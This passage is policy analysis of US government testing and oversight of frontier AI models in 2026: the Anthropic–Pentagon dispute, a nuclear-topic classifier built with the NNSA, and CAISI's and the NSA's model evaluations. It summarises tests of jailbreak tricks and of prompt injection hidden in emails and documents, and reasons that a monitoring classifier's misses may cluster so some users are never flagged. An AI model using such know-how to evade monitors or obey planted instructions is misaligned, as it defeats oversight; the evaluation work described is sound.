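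This is a good reason to buy another model, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. It is less clear whether the department also needed to exclude Anthropic from its contractors' work. The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not address Claude's use inside other companies' products, which is a real difficulty when software has many suppliers. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not raised this problem and that existing rules already restrict subcontractors.

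Anthropic's best argument is that manufacturers should say what their products cannot safely do. If a maker of jet engines warned that an engine would fail above a certain temperature, no air force would call the warning a veto. A supplier that hides such a limit to keep a contract is more dangerous than one that discloses it and loses the contract. The analogy holds for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was mainly technical, but not for surveillance, where the company was also defending its view of democracy. It told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Anthropic's expertise in training language models gives it no special authority over those values, though they may be good ones.

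The dispute could affect future assessments because other developers will have seen what happened to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that in October, 17 former national security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, told the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would discourage safeguards. Under the majority's reading, training a model to refuse a task can count as manipulation, and all the leading developers train their models this way to some extent. A company might therefore hesitate to tell the Pentagon about a weakness, although the ruling also turned on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

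Neither a contract nor a company's policy can replace legislation. A contract binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon reached a deal with another within hours. Company policies can change under pressure, as Anthropic's did when it agreed to drop most of its other restrictions during the talks. A clause allowing "all lawful uses" permits any new kind of surveillance that the law does not address. A defence secretary can also rewrite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

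Congress could set one rule for every supplier and assign someone with access to classified networks to check compliance. The usual objection is that legislation is slow, so a ban might remain in force long after the technology had become safe. For autonomous weapons, a statute could require a model to pass an independent operational test before the armed forces use it, instead of banning the use outright. For surveillance, legislators would have to decide what the government may learn about its citizens, regardless of how well the software works.

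## The nuclear-weapons classifier built by Anthropic and a US government agency

Before Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, it worked for more than a year with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal. NNSA experts tested whether Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon. In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Anthropic could not have built it alone, because US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even when a private citizen works them out from public sources.

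### Secret from the moment of discovery

Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as it exists, whether it comes from a government laboratory, a company or a student. Most government information, by contrast, becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Anyone who communicates or receives the nuclear information, which the act calls restricted data, with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States risks prison, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop someone who is about to do so.

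The Energy Department used the act in 1979 to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and department employees and combined what he learned with public information. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had published together before. A judge blocked the article with a preliminary injunction, though the ruling does not bind other courts. In 1976, a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, had designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

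Language models are good at combining scattered sources, as Morland and Phillips did. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that gave instructions for a bomb could well be communicating restricted data. On this reading of the law, a developer cannot lawfully assemble the expertise to check its own model for such answers, because it would need to know which answers are correct. Physicists hired to write an answer key would themselves be creating restricted data, and former weapons designers on the staff could not tell their colleagues whether the key was right.

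Publicly warning about the risk may add to a developer's legal exposure. In the Progressive case, the judge took the magazine's "reason to believe" as given once the government had shown that the article could do harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could treat a developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from advanced models, as Anthropic did in October 2024.

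According to Zhang and Henderson, the act also lets the energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's answers if either suspects that the model is disclosing nuclear secrets. The government otherwise mostly lacks this power over frontier models. Zhang and Henderson add that the act may override state efforts to regulate the same risk. Anthropic and the NNSA worked together voluntarily, so the limits of these powers have not been tested.

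### Testing in a top secret environment

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported. It then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in a top secret environment.

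This arrangement let NNSA staff judge whether Claude's answers were correct, and whether the answers would save a weapon builder any effort, without telling Anthropic how they knew.

The drawback was that the findings stayed secret too. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic would not make them public because the testing was so sensitive, but that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that could run their own tests. The public therefore cannot tell whether, or how often, Claude gave dangerous answers. The results would be a poor guide to today's models in any case, since both versions of Claude are long out of date.

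### From secret knowledge to a list

A developer can do little about a danger when the information needed to understand it is classified. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the partners dealt with this problem after a year of red-teaming. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier that can check conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter checks email.

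Such a list can work because recognising a dangerous question takes less knowledge than answering it. A customs officer can hold a shipment because a part is on a control list, without knowing what the part does in a weapon. Similarly, the NNSA's experts used their secret knowledge to choose the indicators but did not have to share the physics behind them.

A list of worrying subjects still hints at which subjects matter, so the NNSA had a reason to leave out its most revealing indicators. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, but Anthropic's staff could not have trained the classifier to look for indicators they didn't know about.

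NNSA staff could look for such gaps themselves. They could run a copy of the classifier in a secure room on questions too sensitive to share, and tell Anthropic only what percentage it caught. Anthropic does not mention such a test in its account.

### What the published test measured

The NNSA could not show Anthropic its secret test data, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so the partners tested the classifier on invented conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger set of more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The partners then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

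In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly, which news coverage reported as 96 per cent.

The published rates make it possible to work out what the test set looked like. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a worrying prompt that the classifier missed. If *h* is the share of worrying prompts in the set, then

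(1 − 0.948)*h* = 1 − 0.962, so *h* ≈ 0.73.

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the classifier outside the test, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right well over 99 per cent of the time in ordinary traffic.

A set of about 300 prompts would have included only about 80 harmless ones. By the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, finding no false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent. At that rate, a million harmless questions from students, patients and journalists would set off nearly 40,000 false alarms. Anthropic could easily narrow this uncertainty by testing a few thousand more harmless questions, since these contain no secrets.

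The detection rate is harder to interpret because the classifier's misses probably cluster by subject. It missed about one worrying prompt in 19. If each miss were independent, three worrying prompts in a row would get through only about once in 7,000 attempts, and a person working on a weapon would presumably ask many questions. But if misses cluster, someone interested in a subject missing from the list might never be flagged.

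The score may also be too high, because the partners kept refining the classifier in response to its results. Anthropic does not say whether it set aside any prompts for a final test, a practice the Pentagon's testers follow.

### What happened in real traffic

Anthropic first used the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, as an experiment. According to Anthropic, it performed well, although real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the invented ones. The company gave no detection or false-alarm rate for this stage, but it described two episodes.

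The first was a run of false alarms, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news and the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified them as harmless. The zero false-alarm rate in the published test therefore did not hold in real use, but Anthropic had a way to catch at least some of the mistakes.

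In the second episode, the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red team, which was running routine tests and did not know the classifier was on. This is better evidence than the earlier test in one respect, since nobody had written these prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not report how many prompts there were, and a tester who is trying to sound worrying is easier to catch than someone who is trying to avoid detection.

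It is hard to measure how many dangerous conversations the classifier misses in real traffic. Anthropic could review a random sample of the conversations the classifier did not flag, but the sample would have to be enormous to include even one dangerous conversation, and Anthropic's staff might not recognise it. The NNSA's experts would be more likely to recognise it, but they cannot read the conversations because of user privacy.

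### Whether Claude has anything to hide

*Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025) asks whether the classifier will work. One critic is Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist who argues that AI should meet the same safety standards as other dangerous technology. In the AI Now Institute's summary, published under the same title, she calls Anthropic's promise a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier protects nothing.

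The history of the Atomic Energy Act partly answers Khlaaf's argument. Phillips had no access to secrets either, yet the government thought his design dangerous enough to classify. A model trained only on public text might also combine that text in a way that helps someone build a weapon, though Phillips's case does not show that Claude can. Khlaaf's argument would fail if the NNSA's testers had obtained a dangerous answer from Claude, but they have not published their findings. The classifier's existence is weak evidence that they obtained such an answer, since a cautious agency might want a classifier anyway.

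Khlaaf's doubt about the added risk is also reasonable because a design is not a weapon. Phillips wanted his bomb design to persuade the government to guard plutonium more strictly, because anyone who had the material might be able to do the rest. Zhang and Henderson similarly wonder whether, if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should rely less on restricting information and more on measures aimed at the later steps in making a weapon.

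A classifier can be useful even if Claude knows nothing dangerous, because someone who asks Claude for help with a nuclear weapon is worth noticing even if the answer is wrong. In that case, the classifier would serve more to identify users than to restrict information, and its value would depend on how Anthropic responds to a flag. Anthropic says the classifier is part of its system for identifying misuse but does not explain what happens to flagged users.

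Another weakness is that all the results come from the organisations that built the tool. The NNSA's check of the labels makes the test more credible than a company's own assessment, but the NNSA had written the list of indicators and had an interest in the tool's success. Anthropic also presents the project as proof that voluntary partnerships work, which helps it in arguments over how governments should treat it.

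Scientists from outside the project who hold security clearances could test the classifier on new prompts in a secure room and publish only the number of prompts and the two error rates.

### Other developers

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, so that others could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Its announcement did not name any developer that had agreed to do so. To copy the method, a developer would need the indicators and some of the NNSA experts' time, as well as software. Zhang and Henderson warn that private conversations with the government may work for a few large companies but not for the smaller ones that will reach the same capability later. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a standard way to have a model evaluated.

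The method suits models that run on their developer's own computers, where the developer can filter inputs and outputs. It offers much less protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if such a model contained retrievable nuclear secrets, its weights might legally be secret from the moment of training. The developer could not take the weights back after release, so the government's experts would have to test the model beforehand.

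### The dispute with the government

Anthropic and the Energy Department had been growing closer before the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with the department in *Genesis Mission partnership*, which is about a plan to use AI across US research institutions. The company hoped to expand its work with the department.

President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology put this in doubt. Read literally, the order also barred agencies from testing Claude for dangers, even though the public would go on using it. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology. The statement did not mention the classifier. Three days after Salem's report, Anthropic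 named the department among the defendants in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

The later court rulings seem to allow the work to continue. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the exclusion that survived covers the Pentagon's systems and defence contracts. The NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so that exclusion does not by itself prevent the agency from testing Claude. The department may still choose not to, and it is unclear whether the testing has continued.

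Anthropic owns the classifier software, so it can keep running it without the NNSA. But a newer Claude might give dangerous answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not, and Anthropic would again need experts with security clearances to recognise them and update the list.

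## CAISI, the civilian testing centre in the US Commerce Department

CAISI, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for their ability to hack and to help with biological and chemical weapons. It can publish some of its findings, whereas the NNSA tested Claude for only one danger and kept the results secret. Developers take part voluntarily, and CAISI has no power to stop a release. Its tests seem to have had little effect on the Trump administration's decisions to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026 and hold back one from OpenAI.

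### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an AI safety summit in Britain. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. According to EA Crux Project's wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute started with $10 million, and its consortium had more than 280 member organisations by December 2024.

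In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick began turning the institute into CAISI (NIST, 2025). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying that companies want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, and adding, "And we’re not going to regulate it." Around that time, CIO Dive reported concern that proposed budget cuts and the loss of key staff would leave NIST short of capacity.

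NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, and compares US models with foreign ones. It also helps guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last task conflicts with the others because it gives the centre a reason to withhold any finding that a foreign regulator could use against an American company.

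The centre took its latest name after President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, so the centre's subject has not changed.

### What the developers agreed to

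The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to match the Trump administration's policies.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If CAISI tested only the version with full safeguards, a model that could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refused half of those 60 would score 30, and testers would underestimate the danger from a user who got round the safeguards.

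The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. The TRAINS taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government, gives regular feedback. Few offices employ both people who know how to measure a language model and people who know how real attackers behave, and this collaboration brings them together.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI also began working in March with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluation methods that keep data confidential. If these methods work, a company could have its model tested without seeing the test questions or showing the government the model's weights.

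By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers do therefore share their models, but the number doesn't show how thorough each test was or whether a developer changed anything as a result. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no pass mark or duty to publish.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, looked for such improvements in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI, the British institute, and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, since it may have reported its findings privately and the companies choose what to publish. But it means outsiders can't point to a flaw that was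 fixed because of CAISI.

### A published test of a Chinese model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the centre works when it does publish. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, so CAISI needed no agreement to test it. Its staff downloaded the weights and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its users. To check their setup, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

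The staff then compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, and with leading US models. For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the US models without their developers' external filters, though these versions were still trained to refuse dangerous requests.

The comparison used nine benchmarks. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a flawed version of the program and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. CTF Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model repairs real, public code. GPQA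 Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and the other four benchmarks cover mathematics and science.

The table gives percentage scores on five of the nine, each followed by its standard error. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking puzzles from a sample of them.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | no score | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
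| CTF Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 at building attacks. On the science questions, most of the models scored too close together for the test to distinguish them.

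To combine the benchmarks into one score per model, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. On the resulting scale, a lead of *D* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by

10^(*D*/400).

If one model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task, a model 100 points stronger has a 64 per cent chance and one 400 points stronger has a 91 per cent chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but well behind the best US models.

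CAISI's most useful finding came from PortBench, a coding test that no developer could have trained a model on. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability lay roughly between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The test covers only one kind of programming, so the result does not completely refute Z.ai's claim, but it shows why a government tester should have some test questions of its own.

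CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and well-known tricks for getting round refusals tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with no malicious wording, it never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

CAISI then tested whether an attacker could take over GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it read while working for someone else. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI also used software to tailor attacks to the model. These took more attempts to succeed than attacks on other open-weight models, but fewer than attacks on the US models.

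These results have limits, several of which CAISI acknowledges. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusal training, so the safeguard results show only how easily a person could misuse it through prompts. The biology test measured how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as dangerous. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw in one program to exploit, which is easier than finding a new flaw and breaking into a defended network.

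The error margins also leave out some of the uncertainty. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2's standard errors were under 1.5 points, but its scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent when CAISI did not use a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A model's score can therefore depend more on how testers prompt it than on which questions they choose.

### Removals, resignations and a halt to reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, though his recent work for a company that the centre tests would also have been a reasonable concern. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

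The White House became involved in CAISI partly because the Commerce Department invited it. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which carries a Reuters summary of a story in The Information, Lutnick asked two White House officials in about April to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

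In May the notice about the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the government's website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, says White House officials ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI. The text is still on a press-release site, and CAISI continued testing models after the notice was removed.

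The Journal reported in June that Cairncross and others had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified test of hacking ability. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum published at about the same time left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

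The halt was not complete. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST published it as *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. NIST's news page also lists guidance, issued under the centre's new name, on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. The Associated Press therefore slightly overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the GLM-5.2 assessment is still the newest on the centre's page. If CAISI is allowed to publish its results on Chinese models but not on American ones, the public record will be lopsided even if every report is accurate.

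Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that Raman, an engineer who leads the office above CAISI in the department, became acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

In October, according to The Information, the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting line that former officials described to the Associated Press in November fits this plan. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

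### Who restricted Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In mid-June 2026 the US government limited access to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to US citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic then suspended Fable 5, presumably because a company that sells to the public cannot easily check every user's citizenship.

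The Commerce Department formally issued the restriction, but Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, who heads the Commerce Department, apparently had less influence than they did. Politico also lists Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, among the officials who discussed the first response.

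Transformer and the Financial Express call the measure an export restriction, but neither names the statute behind it. Commerce usually restricts exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, which would explain a limit based on citizenship. If the department relied on this act, it used a law meant to keep technology from foreigners rather than to determine whether a product is safe.

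The authority behind the delay of GPT-5.6 is even less clear. Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model and then approved it, but does not mention a formal order. US developers do not need a licence to release a model, so OpenAI may have agreed to wait.

Fall received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and his staff at CAISI seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on the decision. But Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials on the Monday after the White House's first response, so CAISI had some part in what followed. Nobody has published CAISI's results for the restricted models.

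Sources also disagree about the reasons for the restriction. The Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, links it to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, while Transformer presents it as a response to what Mythos could do. Both may have played a part, and a published test result would have made it easier to judge how much each mattered. If CAISI had found that the new models were much better at attacking networks than anything already on sale, the government would have had a good technical reason to act.

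The decision to reopen access also seems to have been political. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring it, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, argued for terms more favourable to the industry. Neither Transformer nor the Financial Express mentions a repair that made the models safe enough to release, or a new test that showed they were.

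The GLM-5.2 assessment contains the kind of evidence needed for such a decision. Keeping a model from foreigners achieves little if they can download one that is just as good. CAISI's scores suggest that they could not in June 2026, because GLM-5.2 was far behind even Mythos Preview at building attacks. The scores also suggest that a restriction would delay foreigners' access to similar capabilities for only a limited time, because GLM-5.2 had matched a four-month-old US model. Even during that time, a rule based on citizenship would not stop American criminals from using the restricted model.

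### Two comparisons with the British budget

CAISI is weak partly because it has much less money than AISI, though published comparisons differ. The Associated Press reported that CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer reported that AISI has almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff.

The two comparisons imply similar British budgets but start from different figures for CAISI's funding. Transformer puts that funding at about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. Without the loan, the figure is about $10 million. Six times $15 million is $90 million, and eight times $10 million is $80 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to CAISI's long-term funding, since the loan runs out.

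If Transformer's ratios are right, AISI has up to twice as much money per employee as CAISI. The extra money could pay for computing time and outside specialists, although salaries and accounting also differ between the two countries.

Several proposals in Congress would increase CAISI's funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee worked on in June, would give it $20 million, the most House rules allowed for the bill. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. The extra money would let CAISI test more models more thoroughly, but would not have given Fall a vote on Mythos 5.

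### Publishing results or keeping them in the White House

Supporters of a larger role for the security agencies can point to the agencies' knowledge of enemies and their ability to keep dangerous results secret. Secrecy matters most before a release, when a report on how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers more than anyone else. Even the published finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks might help a criminal choose a model, although anyone could have discovered it in an afternoon.

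There is also a case for having the testers report to the White House. In June, a competent test by an office without political backing barely affected the decision. Testers who report directly to the president's advisers would at least be nearby when those advisers decide. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

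The case for a civilian body depends on publication. When CAISI publishes its tasks, settings and error margins, other researchers can repeat its public tests and find mistakes. Hospitals and small companies, which cannot see classified assessments, can also use the results to choose a model. Intelligence agencies have their own reasons to value a model that hacks well, so outsiders will find it harder to trust them when they say a model is safe.

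OpenAI wants CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Its support shows that a developer can work with the centre, but OpenAI is not neutral. According to the Journal's report, companies may also worry that security officials will delay their releases, and they would be more comfortable with a civilian office that has no power to block releases. Sacks thinks an overzealous process would slow deployment whoever runs it.

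A security agency could run the secret part of a test, and CAISI could publish an outline of it. Close White House control would make this harder. Cairncross helped stop CAISI's reports, and under the October plan its senior officials would work for him. If they later stayed silent about a US model, outsiders could not tell whether the model was safe, the findings were too sensitive, or someone wanted to avoid embarrassment.

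CAISI's tasks are not set out in statute, unlike those of DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, so an administration can easily change them. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's tasks into law. That would help, but the 2025 cuts at DOT&E show that a legal duty to test does not guarantee the staff to do it.

Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. The Energy Department has secure computers and the experts who tested Claude for nuclear risks. The Defense Department would be a worse choice, because it buys these models and has spent much of 2026 in court against one of the companies that make them.

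### What is left for CAISI under the September accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia did, though they were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May.

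The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who are supposed to check those standards. An independent committee of each board would aim to meet by the same day to review compliance.

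External auditors could do a lot of good, because they may get closer to a company's daily work than CAISI does and a company can hire them without waiting for Congress. But the company pays them, limits what they see and can end the contract. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies set up or hire their own evaluators.

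Financial auditing, whose terms the accord already borrows, offers one answer. US companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, but since 2002 a public oversight board has inspected the auditors of listed companies. CAISI could likewise inspect AI auditors by repeating a sample of their tests with private questions like those in PortBench. Under a similar proposal in the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license and oversee the auditors. Leading developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

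Auditors also need agreed methods, especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake along the way. An agent that booked the flight with somebody else's credit card would pass. CAISI belongs to a standards agency, so it should be good at writing a common method for testing agents.

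Some tests will still need the government. The signatories' auditors have no reason to test Chinese models, and auditors without security clearances cannot use classified information about an enemy's methods. CAISI can already test Chinese models under its present mandate, and its agreements allow for tests that use classified information.

CAISI's role will depend partly on the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced in early October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, and Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case against Anthropic, is also a member. The group has 120 days to make recommendations on matters including cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report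 security breaches.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center sees these appointments as a sign that the administration will treat model safety as a national security matter and decide it in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. It is too early to tell whether he is right. The Force could recommend that CAISI inspect the auditors and publish its findings, which would cost very little compared with what the six companies spend on AI.

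## The NSA's classified test of AI hacking ability

In June 2026, President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the main role in deciding which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should see them before anyone else. The NSA is a natural choice because its staff know how real attacks on computer networks work. It is also far less used to publishing findings than CAISI. That same month, the White House told CAISI to stop releasing its model assessments. The NSA's test and its threshold are secret, and the administration has refused to release even the rules for taking part.

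### What the order asks for

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI hacking ability and design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The agencies had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the section does not mention CAISI.

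A model that reaches a certain threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model", but the order gives no number for the threshold and does not describe it publicly. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which allows them to share very little.

The NSA's director makes the key determination after consulting White House officials and others, but the order is not entirely clear about what that determination covers. Under a strict reading, the director chooses the threshold. A later clause allows developers to ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it, without naming an official. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, assumes that the director also decides on individual models. This is probably true in practice, since few other officials would have the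 expertise to overrule the NSA on a hacking test.

Once a model counts as covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The aim is to let defenders, such as an electricity company, use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals have anything as capable. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might get access to covered models.

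Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though lawyers and reporters often describe it as a preview before public release. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. The order also does not require anyone to act when the period ends, even if the test results are alarming.

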